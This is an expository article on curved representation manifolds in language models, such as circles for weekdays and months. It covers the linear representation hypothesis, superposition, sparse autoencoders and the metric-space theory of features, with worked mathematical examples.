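# Curved representation manifolds in large language models and the sparse dictionaries used to read them

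## Features as directions, and the dictionaries built on that idea

A representation manifold is a curve, loop or surface that a neural network's internal states trace out as a concept changes value, for instance as the month runs from January to December. Researchers have found such shapes in large language models for concepts including dates, colours, temperatures and numbers. This complicates interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network has learned from the numbers inside it, because many of the field's tools are based on the simpler assumption that each concept has one straight direction. A popular tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that breaks each internal state down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

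### Activations and how to look at them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, and the last layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector at a given token and layer is called an *activation*, and the space of all such vectors, activation space, usually has thousands of dimensions. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the layers read from and write to one running vector per token, called the *residual stream*.

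*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) considers a model that has just read "The keys on the table" and examines its activation at "table". A *linear probe* for grammatical number computes a weighted sum of that activation's entries and predicts a plural subject if the sum exceeds a threshold. *Steering* adds a suitable vector to the same activation, which can raise the probability of "are" relative to "is". A successful probe shows only that the activation contains the information in readable form. Finding out whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

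Probing results also depend on how the experimenter defines the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black stones versus white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers. The board state looked non-linear until the probes used the right definition, so a concept that seems to have no direction may have one when defined differently.

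Researchers mostly compare directions using *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The classic use is the word analogy. In the famous example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose cosine similarity is highest with the vector for "queen". The method is less reliable than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues point out that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

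*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of activations spreads most, in order of spread. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, applied it to activations from the model Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", covering 22 clock hours and all seven days. The first component mostly followed the clock time. The seven days formed a circle, in calendar order, in the plane of the second and third components. A plot of only the first two components would have shown that circle edge-on, so not seeing a shape in a PCA plot is weak evidence that the shape is absent.

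### The linear representation hypothesis

In its standard form the hypothesis is a formula for activations. Write x(t) for the activation that a text t produces. Then

x(t) = f₁(t)·v₁ + f₂(t)·v₂ + … + fₚ(t)·vₚ

where each v is a fixed direction of length 1, one per feature, and each f(t) is a number for how strongly that feature is present in the text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) attaches three conditions. The number of directions p is much larger than the dimension of the space. Any two directions are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their dot product stays below some small ε in absolute value. And only a few of the coefficients, at most k, differ from zero on any one input. The version that people who work with sparse autoencoders usually assume, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) sets it out, also makes the coefficients non-negative and adds a constant bias vector.

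The modern form of the idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, who worked mainly at the AI company Anthropic. They expected features to be directions because most of a network's arithmetic is linear. If a feature has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out with a single weighted sum, whereas a feature stored in a non-linear code would first need decoding. They claim linearity only for the step from feature values to activation. The features themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the text, since a property such as sarcasm can't be computed as a weighted sum of a sentence's words.

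Good examples support the idea that features are directions. Levine cites work on several open chat models in which a single direction in the residual stream predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Experimenters could also switch refusal on or off by adding or subtracting that direction.

Researchers differ on how much the hypothesis claims. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, but it is hard to say what would refute the weak one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, make a distinction that matters more for manifolds. They separate the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line from the claim that a model's state is a sparse sum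 of such representations. The state could still be a sparse sum even if some of its terms were not lines.

If the formula does hold, people looking for the dictionary of directions have some reason to think there is a right answer. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, in that case, when the texts include every combination of features, any other dictionary that describes every activation perfectly with even one fewer entry must use at least twice as many entries on some input.

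### Superposition

If features had to be exactly perpendicular to each other, a space of n dimensions could hold only n of them. It can hold far more if they only have to be almost perpendicular. For any fixed tolerance ε, the number of unit vectors whose pairwise dot products stay within ε of zero grows exponentially with the dimension, roughly as e raised to a constant times ε²n. In *superposition*, a network uses these almost-perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which causes some cross-talk between the features.

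Levine computes the cross-talk in a small case. Five features lie in a plane, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is v₁ + v₂. Its dot product with v₁ should be 1 but is 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The dot products with the three absent features are all negative (−0.5, −0.5 and −1.62), so they are removed by the *ReLU*, one of the most common non-linear steps in neural networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If all five features were present at strength 1, their vectors would cancel and none of the features could be read, so superposition works only when features are sparse.

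Elhage and colleagues observed this in a tiny network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

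Once a layer has stored features, a later layer has to read them back with simple operations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats storage and retrieval separately and finds that linear reading reduces capacity compared with more sophisticated decoding. Even so, the number of features that a layer can both store and read out linearly is still exponential in the number of neurons.

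### Sparse autoencoders

Suppose the hypothesis is true of some model. The activations are there to record, but nobody knows the directions or the coefficients, and both have to come out of the same data. This is the old problem of dictionary learning, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the version of it that interpretability researchers apply to language models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic design, here with shorter symbols:

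z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The *encoder*, a matrix E with offsets b and c, turns the activation x into a long list z of non-negative coefficients. The *decoder* multiplies each coefficient by its column of the dictionary D and adds up the results to get x̂, the reconstruction. Each column is an *atom*. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small over many activations:

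‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other is the sum of the coefficients times a constant λ, and it pushes most coefficients to zero. The atoms have to keep length 1, because otherwise the network could halve every coefficient and double the length of every atom, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. For this reason, *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, resets the atoms to unit length after every training batch.

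A toy case with two dimensions and three atoms shows the parts at work. Let the atoms be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, −1), and let the activation be x = (3.8, 2.4). Say that training has left the encoder with the rows (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (0, −1), and with all offsets at zero. The rows give 3.8 − 1.8 = 2, then 3, then −2.4, and the ReLU turns the −2.4 into 0. The decoder computes

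2·(1, 0) + 3·(0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4)

so two atoms rebuild the activation exactly and the third stays silent. The encoder's rows differ from the atoms for a reason. Plain dot products of x with d₁ and d₂ would have given 3.8 and 4.2, each inflated by the other atom, just as in the pentagon.

However, the loss is lowest when the coefficients are slightly smaller than the exact answer. With λ = 0.1, the exact coefficients 2 and 3 give a penalty of 0.5. Coefficients of 1.97 and 2.97 give a penalty of 0.494 and a reconstruction error of about 0.003, for a lower total of about 0.497. The penalty thus shrinks every active coefficient slightly. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the *TopK* variant, which drops the penalty, keeps only the k largest coefficients on each input and sets the others to zero. In the toy case, k = 2 would leave the 2 and the 3 unchanged. TopK also lets the researcher set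 the sparsity directly instead of searching for a good λ.

OpenAI researchers used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute, so even a dictionary of that size lost a good deal of information.

Close reconstruction does not prove that the atoms are the model's own features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active atom per input could reconstruct every input perfectly by spreading its atoms densely through the space, yet reveal no structure. Classical theorems guarantee that dictionary learning finds the true directions, but only if the coefficients are exactly sparse and the combinations of features are well spread. Levine observes that real activations don't meet these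 conditions, because features in text tend to occur together.

### A concept that comes back to where it started

The months can sit 30° apart on a circle, from January at 0° to December at 330°, each with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the month's angle. Engels and colleagues found the months in calendar order around circles of this kind in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

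A single number, the angle, specifies where a month lies on the loop, so the loop's *intrinsic dimension* is one. Its *ambient dimension* is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all of it, which for a loop is at least two. A single direction is not enough to distinguish every point on the loop. Along the horizontal axis, for example, February and December are both at 0.87, and April and October are both at 0. Any other axis also gives some different points the same value, because a closed curve projected onto a line has to double back.

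A loop needs at least two ambient dimensions, but it can occupy more. If each month gets a third coordinate, 0.5·cos 2θ, the loop rises at January and July and dips at April and October, like the rim of a saddle. No plane contains it any more, though one angle still locates every point. Neuroscientists encountered this distinction earlier and speak of "embedding" dimension where interpretability researchers often say "ambient". According to *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020), recordings from the brain region that tracks head direction in mice fall on a loop with one intrinsic dimension and potentially many embedding dimensions. PCA can find a flat subspace that holds such a loop, but tracing the curve inside it requires other methods.

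Calling twelve points, one for each month, a "manifold" slightly overstates the evidence. The researcher draws the curve between January and February, and the model may or may not use the positions in between. Gupta and colleagues think it mostly does not for weekdays, because in their experiments the ring behaved more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the term is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

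The months of the year form a loop, which fits badly into the formula for activations. An atom with a non-negative coefficient covers a ray, a half-line from the origin, and position along the ray measures how much of something is present, but October is not a larger amount of April. Nor does the loop divide into two ordinary features that vary independently, which is roughly why Engels and colleagues call such features irreducible. The SAE's loss doesn't depend on whether a concept is a ray or a loop, so training will still settle on some set of atoms for the months, perhaps a small group that covers the whole year, or perhaps separate atoms for separate stretches of it (*tiling*).

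## What a curved feature contradicts in the linear picture

People who call a model's representations linear may mean any of four things:

- *Additivity*: an activation is a sum of contributions, one from each feature present.
- *Linear readability*: a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers the feature.
- *One direction per feature*: a feature has a single direction and varies only in strength.
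- *Sparse superposition*: few features are present at once, and almost perpendicular directions let the model store more of them than it has dimensions.

A loop has to contradict only one of these claims, as the days of the week show. It can look like a counterexample to all of them because discussions of the linear representation hypothesis often treat them as one claim.

Put the seven days on a circle of radius 1, about 51.4° apart, in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors p and q. When a text mentions the day at angle θ, the activation is

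x = cos θ·p + sin θ·q + (contributions from other features)

Additivity holds, because the weekday contributes one vector to a sum. Linear readability also holds, because the dot products of x with p and q give cos θ and sin θ, apart from a little interference. A linear probe can pick out a single day. The dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 on Tuesday, 0.62 on Monday and Wednesday, and negative on the other four days, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Tuesday. But a linear probe can't pick out every group of days, because a threshold cuts the circle along a straight line. It can separate the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

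A circular weekday feature is also compatible with sparse superposition. Its plane can be inactive in texts that mention no weekday, and it can be almost perpendicular to the directions of other features. But the circle contradicts the claim that each feature has a single direction. If the weekday varied only in strength along some direction v, the points for all seven days would lie on a line, and a line meets a circle in at most two points.

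Engels and colleagues change the formula for activations to match:

x(t) = V₁f₁(t) + V₂f₂(t) + …

Each V is now a matrix whose few columns span a feature's subspace, and each f(t) is a short list of numbers instead of a single number. Any unit vector in one feature's subspace must have a dot product of at most δ, in absolute value, with any unit vector in another's. They prove that the number of features that fit is still exponential in the dimension of the space, but if features have up to m dimensions, the exponent in this lower bound shrinks by a factor of m². For planes, the exponent is a quarter of what it is for single directions. Their upper bound is exponentially larger. If the true number is near the lower bound, a model can represent far more features by fitting each into as few dimensions as possible.

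### When a plane is more than two directions

One could object that the model just has two ordinary features, since the weekday is written above as two terms, p with strength cos θ and q with strength sin θ. To answer this objection, Engels and colleagues need a definition of a feature that cannot be split into smaller ones.

They define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns d numbers to each input in some set, and they call the feature active on that set. Now rotate and shift the coordinates, split them into two groups a and b, and look at their joint distribution over the inputs where the feature is active. The feature is *reducible* if some choice of rotation, shift and split makes at least one of these equations true:

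separable: p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b)

mixture: p(a, b) = w·p(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·r(a, b)

Separability means that a and b are statistically independent. In the equation for a mixture, w lies strictly between 0 and 1, δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, and r is the distribution of the remaining inputs, which doesn't overlap with the first part. A mixture is a feature that has fewer dimensions on some of its inputs. Latitude and longitude might be a separable pair, and a dog's breed, with one axis per breed, might be a mixture.

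A feature is *irreducible* if no choice satisfies either equation. A continuous circle is irreducible for two reasons. For any perpendicular axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are never independent. Also, no line contains more than two of the circle's points.

Real activations are too noisy for exact equations, so the paper also has two graded scores. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

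S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable tells about the other, and it is zero for independent variables. The *ε-mixture index* is the largest share of the feature's values that fits into a thin band:

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

The maximum is over all directions v and offsets c, and ε was 0.1 for the weekdays. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. On two synthetic examples, a reducible feature had S = 0.37 bits and M = 0.64, and an irreducible one had S = 2.68 bits and M = 0.18. The weekdays in GPT-2 small had S = 0.95 bits and M = 0.475. The weekdays are therefore more irreducible than typical groups of atoms in the same model, but both of their scores are closer to those of the reducible example.

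### Searching a dictionary for loops

Each activation mixes many features, so the weekday circle doesn't show up in a plot of whole activations. Engels and colleagues searched for it among the atoms of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They reasoned that an SAE with only two atoms for the weekday plane would need both of them on almost every weekday, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training should therefore produce many atoms around the circle, with only some of them active on any one day. Neighbouring atoms would then have high cosine similarity, so grouping atoms by similarity should gather the whole circle into one group. They tested this on synthetic data containing two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. The groups from a 64-atom SAE matched the two planes and reproduced both circles almost exactly.

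For GPT-2 small, they took a public SAE with about 25,000 atoms at layer 7, split the atoms into 1,000 groups with a standard clustering algorithm, and inspected about 500 groups by eye. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs with 65,536 atoms each. That was too many for the same algorithm, so they linked each atom to its two most similar atoms, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a group. This gave roughly 2,700 groups at layer 8, and they inspected about 2,000 of them. They suggest that the grouping would improve if it also considered which atoms fire together.

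To see what a group of atoms represents, they ran activations through the SAE and set every atom outside the group to zero. They then applied PCA to the reconstructions, skipping inputs on which no atom in the group fired. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral they found the days and the months again, with some extra tokens in sensible places, such as "winter" between December and January and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday.

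The circles mostly appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component followed how strongly the concept was present. This strength also set the circle's radius, so the whole shape is perhaps closer to a cone.

In a ranking of the 1,000 GPT-2 groups by S times (1 − M), the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Under another way of combining the scores, the months dropped to 105th. The search found little else, and in Mistral no other group was obviously both interesting and irreducible. Engels and colleagues don't know whether this is because they failed to interpret some high-scoring groups, because most such features have more than two dimensions, because the clustering is too weak, or because there are few such features.

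### Arithmetic on the calendar

Finding a circle in the activations doesn't show that the model computes with it. To test that, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". The prompts covered every combination of seven days and seven durations, and a similar set covered months.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
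|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has the circles. The two larger models failed at the same sums when they were written in mathematical notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

The intervention changes the model's internal representation of the day without changing the prompt. At the token for the day, the experimenters reduced the activation to its top five principal components and fitted a linear map from those to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α numbers the day from 0 to 6. They then moved the activation to another day's point on this circle. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts, because the model might also encode the day there. They measured the result in *logits*, the raw scores that the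 model converts into probabilities, as the original answer's logit minus the logit of the answer for the new day.

In the early layers, changing the position on the circle moved the output almost as far as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the top five components. So two numbers were enough to produce most of the day's effect, with everything else set to its average. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

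The same experiment also worked with the plane from the SAE search. At layer 8 of Mistral, the specially fitted circle gave an average logit difference of −2.58. A difference of that size makes the new answer about thirteen times as probable as the old one. The SAE's plane gave −2.01, which corresponds to about seven times as probable. The SAE's plane transferred better to other layers. When both layer-8 circles were applied at layer 6, the fitted one had almost no effect (0.03), while the SAE's plane still gave −2.32.

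They also moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, at radii from 0 to 2 and a hundred angles. The model's top answer depended mainly on the angle. There are also signs of a circle in how the model represents its answer. In Mistral's layer 29, a regression on the starting day and the duration, each treated as a category, explained 70.4% of the variance in the last token's activation. Adding the cosine and sine of the answer's position in the week raised this to 84.6%.

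### What still counts as linear

The paper was first titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). "One-Dimensionally" was added later, after an argument about what "linear" meant. As part of that argument, Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition in *Toy Models* had combined two separate claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Features are linear in the mathematical sense if adding their vectors combines the features and multiplying a feature's vector by a number changes only how intensely the feature is present.

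Olah thinks the mathematical sense of linearity matters far more. In his view, most interpretability work can adapt with little change to features that have several dimensions, but if adding and scaling don't mean what researchers assume, they would have to start over, beginning with how to make sense of a network's weights.

A loop can meet both requirements, but the scaling rule restricts its shape. Each point on the loop defines a ray from the origin or another fixed zero point. Moving along a ray can change only how strongly a meaning is present, so different meanings, such as Tuesday and Friday, must lie at different angles. The cones in GPT-2 and Mistral fit this description well, since distance from the centre varied with intensity and angle varied with the day.

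On this view, the success of linear probes and steering vectors is not evidence that features are one-dimensional. A probe for "Tuesday" targets a meaning chosen in advance, and that meaning corresponds to one ray. Olah describes a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none privileged over the others.

He considered requiring linear readability as well but left the question open. The vectors for nearby points on a manifold are almost parallel, so a linear readout for Tuesday always picks up some of the signal for Monday. A model that needs to tell neighbours apart may bend the manifold into more dimensions. He therefore warns against assuming that, if the first few principal components show a clean circle, everything else is noise. For example, a flat plot of the weekdays can hide a third dimension.

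Engels and colleagues accept the distinction. In the published version, they call their features linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

### Hard cases

The standard formula can reproduce the weekday circle if we replace the single weekday feature with seven features, "is Monday", "is Tuesday" and so on. Each day gets an atom that points to its place on the circle, with coefficient 1 on that day and 0 on all others. Every feature then has one direction, and only one is active at a time. However, neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so this description violates the linear picture's assumption that features are nearly perpendicular.

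The seven atoms also don't capture the order of the weekdays. Mendel (2024) argues in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that the weekdays' order on the circle is much more interesting than high similarity between them or a shared subspace would be. Under the superposition hypothesis, the relative positions of the vectors don't matter as long as they are far enough apart.

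If the seven directions were perpendicular, every day would be equally far from every other and there would be no order to find. With equally common days, the mixture index M would be 6/7, or 0.86, because six of the seven days have a value of exactly zero on Monday's axis. On an ideal circle, M is 2/7, or 0.29, because no thin band holds more than two days. The exact definition works less well here than the graded score because, taken literally, it makes even seven separate points on a circle a mixture, since a line can pass through Monday and miss the rest.

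Olah treats continuity as the sign of a genuine multidimensional feature. If the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the weekday loop is probably more than seven labels. Engels and colleagues tested something close to this at layer 30 of Mistral by projecting phrases such as "very late on Monday" onto the plane for the weekday names alone. Phrases about early in a day shifted towards the previous day, and phrases about late in a day shifted towards the next. This is good evidence that the model can place times between days, but the test involved no intervention. The result is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' view that the loop behaves mostly like seven separate states.

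Correlated yes-or-no features are harder to classify. Suppose one direction represents whether a text is in French and another whether it mentions Paris. If 40% of texts have both properties, 40% have neither and 10% have each one alone, the four combinations form the corners of a square. Even the best choice of axes leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information, so the pair isn't separable, though few people would call it a single two-dimensional feature. The pair does count as a mixture, because 80% of the texts lie on the diagonal from "neither" to "both". Any two noiseless yes-or-no features have an M of at least 0.5, because at least half of the texts must share an answer to one of the questions. The weekdays in GPT-2 scored 0.475, only slightly lower. The calendar order and the interventions are much better evidence than this score that the weekdays form one feature.

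Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on how the model uses a subspace. A subspace would count as a representation if copying its contents from one prompt to another always made the model give the first prompt's answer. It would be reducible if the effects of two perpendicular parts added up. They set this definition aside because it requires a fixed set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search for features.

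A loop leaves most of the linear picture standing, but some codes don't. Csordás and colleagues (2024) studied GRUs, networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. Lee and colleagues cite their finding that such networks encode a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion. A toy code shows why storing things by magnitude is so disruptive. Let the letters A and B have perpendicular directions, and let the network store a two-letter word by adding the first letter at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.1:

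AA = (1.1, 0), AB = (1, 0.1), BA = (0.1, 1), BB = (0, 1.1)

These four points lie on one straight line, in the order given. Along that line the first letter goes A, A, B, B, so a linear probe can read it with one threshold. The second letter goes A, B, A, B, and no single threshold on a weighted sum can separate the As from the Bs. To read it, a decoder has to identify the first letter, subtract its contribution and decode the remainder. The contributions still add up, but the second letter is not linearly readable. Olah's rule about scaling also fails, because a tenth of "A in first place" is "A in second place" and not a weaker "A in first place".

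### Features without any direction

Even a very loose definition of direction assumes that everything a model knows has its own place in activation space. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind argues against that assumption in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith's target is the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which covers "all (or the vast majority of)" the features that networks use, combined with the assumption that each atom has a single meaning that people can understand. If both were true, a long enough list of atoms would completely describe the model.

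Part of the objection is that a catalogue of SAE atoms may not show how the model works. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, with six atoms. An SAE with more atoms than it needs may instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". This catalogue is longer and more precise, but it obscures how the model combines colours with shapes. Some atoms may also stand for steps inside a computation, such as a counter in a loop, whose meaning no one could guess from the text alone.

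Smith's more radical claim, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that knowledge can be *tacit*. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it came out ahead in a search 200 moves deep. The program's behaviour then reflects a fact about the position, but no internal variable contains the reason. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model and uses chess only to prove that tacit knowledge is possible. The essay also accepts that many features have directions. In a later review, Smith wrote that a better title would have said that the hypothesis "is wrong".

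Manifolds are relevant to only part of this dispute. In the discussion below the essay, Smith cites the weekday circles as evidence that the model of one-dimensional features is incomplete. But a circle that an experimenter can find and rotate is still an explicit representation, so the circles don't support the argument about tacit knowledge.

### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

Sparse superposition has also been challenged on other grounds. In an essay of 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for it, neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things. His best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that fires for cats and for cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). In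 excerpts on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of the neuron responses he counted have one main function. Neel Nanda, head of interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that this was "not a significant update to the big picture" and that the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports. Even if neurons had single meanings, that would not rule out superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL, another model in Cammarata's audit, has 307,200 neurons that all write to a stream of 1,600 dimensions, so if each neuron had a distinct meaning, the stream would have to carry far more directions than it has dimensions.

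## A concept as a space with distances

On the weekday circle, Tuesday sits next to Wednesday and far from Saturday. The points could be in calendar order even if their spacing were arbitrary, so a plot showing that order doesn't establish that distances on the circle match distances in the week. Chris Olah and Josh Batson of Anthropic suspected that the spacing matters, and that some manifolds bend in complicated ways because this produces particular distances between their points. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) works out when distances along a manifold match distances between the values of a concept.

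### Features that take values

They begin with a version of the formula for activations that separates strength from direction:

x(t) = ρ₁(t)·v₁(t) + ρ₂(t)·v₂(t) + …

Each ρ(t) is a non-negative number that measures how strongly a feature is present in the text t. Each v(t) is a unit vector that can point anywhere within that feature's subspace. If v(t) is the same for every text, this is the standard formula of the linear representation hypothesis; otherwise, its direction shows which value the feature takes. In the weekday cones that Engels and colleagues found, ρ is the distance from the tip and v gives the position around the cone.

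Next, they define a feature as the set of values its concept can take, together with a distance between any two values. Mathematicians call this a *metric space*. The definition covers three familiar cases:

- An atomic feature, such as "mentions the Eiffel Tower", has a single value and is either present or absent.
- A hierarchical feature has separate values on a tree, and the distance counts the branches between them. A spaniel is closer to a terrier than to a trout.
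- A continuous feature has values on a line, a circle or a surface.

A feature's definition includes the distances between its values, so the same values can form different features. The dates of a year form a line if 31 December is counted as 364 days from 1 January, and a circle if it is counted as one day away.

### Same shape, different spacing

The *continuous correspondence hypothesis* is that a map φ gives each value z its own unit vector φ(z), and that a small change in the value changes the vector only slightly. The vectors φ(z) for all values make up the representation manifold.

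Modell and colleagues conclude that φ is a *homeomorphism*, which means that its inverse is also continuous, so nearby points on the manifold always represent nearby values. This needs one more assumption, without which nearby points can represent distant values. For example, let z be the time of year, running from 0 up to but not including 1, with ordinary distance, and let φ map z to the point (cos 2πz, sin 2πz) on a circle. Every moment gets its own point, and small changes in z move the point only slightly. But the last minute of December lands beside the first minute of January, even though their z values are almost 1 apart.

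Modell and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the set of values is *compact*, which loosely means that it is bounded and includes its own edges. The time of year in this example isn't compact because its end point, 1, is missing. Adding 1 wouldn't solve the problem, since 0 and 1 would then share a place on the circle. We can solve it by measuring distance around the circle, which makes late December and early January neighbours.

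To prove the general case, suppose that the vectors φ(z₁), φ(z₂), … approach φ(z) while the values z₁, z₂, … stay away from z. Because the set of values is compact, some subsequence of them converges to a value w different from z. By continuity, the corresponding vectors approach φ(w), so φ(w) = φ(z). This contradicts the hypothesis that different values have different vectors.

*How high is 'high'?* (Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) informally describes a homeomorphism as a change that may bend, twist or stretch a shape but not cut or puncture it. An interval becomes a curve with two ends, and a circle becomes a closed loop. The number of pieces and holes and the order of points along a line stay the same, but the distances between points can change completely.

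If a concept has finitely many values, a homeomorphism between it and its manifold means very little. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, point out that a set of three abstract items is homeomorphic to any three distinct points in space. The seven weekdays are likewise homeomorphic to seven distinct points in scrambled order. Topology reflects calendar order only if the weekdays are samples from a continuous loop that also contains times such as midnight on Tuesday.

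An *isometry* also preserves the lengths of paths, up to a choice of unit. The shape can still look irregular. For example, Whiteley and colleagues analysed photographs of a car taken every 5° around it, each with 110,592 pixel values. In the first three principal components, the photographs form a bent and twisted loop, but they are roughly evenly spaced along it, like the camera positions.

The calendar loops in language models are also bent. Modell and colleagues took the weekday and month representations from layer 8 of Mistral 7B, scaled each to length 1 and plotted three principal components. From above, both loops look like the circles that Engels and colleagues published. From the side, they rise and fall along the third component. The days and months could still be evenly spaced along their loops, but a flat plot can't show whether they are, because it shortens the stretches where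 the loop climbs. Modell and colleagues suspect that the bending is useful because it lets a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates compute more functions of the day or month.

### From similarity to path length

Their other hypothesis concerns cosine similarity. For any two values whose distance d is below some small limit, it requires

cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d²)

where g is a smooth function with a negative slope at zero, g′(0) < 0. In other words, similarity falls as values move apart, and it falls in the same way everywhere on the manifold. The theorem about path lengths follows almost entirely from three lines:

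‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2·g(d²)

g(d²) ≈ 1 + g′(0)·d²

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0))·d

The first line holds because the squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The second approximates g near zero, where g equals 1 because every vector has similarity 1 with itself. Substituting this approximation into the first line gives the third. A short step of length d in the concept therefore becomes a step of about √(−2g′(0)) times d on the manifold.

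If we cut a path of length L into n equal steps, the error in each step is at most proportional to (L/n)², so the total error is at most proportional to L²/n and goes to zero as n grows. The length of any path on the manifold is therefore exactly √(−2g′(0)) times its length in the concept. This factor depends only on the slope of g at zero, and it is the same for every path, so the shortest paths in the concept correspond to the shortest paths on the manifold. *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance* (2021) contains an earlier result of this kind for values that lie on a sphere.

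The square in g(d²) is needed for the curve to have a finite length. If similarity instead fell as 1 − d, a step of length d would become a step of length √(2d). Cutting a path of length 1 into 100 equal steps would then give a total length of about 14, and cutting it into 10,000 would give about 141. The curve would be so jagged that the total would grow without limit as the steps got shorter.

The following loop in four dimensions satisfies the hypothesis:

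φ(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 3t, sin 3t)/√2

Two points an angle s apart have cosine similarity (cos s + cos 3s)/2. For small s, this is about 1 − 2.5s², so g′(0) = −2.5 and the stretch factor is √5, or about 2.24. Every arc of the loop is √5 times as long as the corresponding arc of a unit circle. The whole loop has length 14.0, compared with 6.3 for the circle.

Cosine similarity alone would be misleading here. Two points 60° apart on this loop have a similarity of −0.25, while two 120° apart have +0.25, so the more distant pair looks closer. The theorem still holds because it uses similarity only between near neighbours and adds up distances along the curve.

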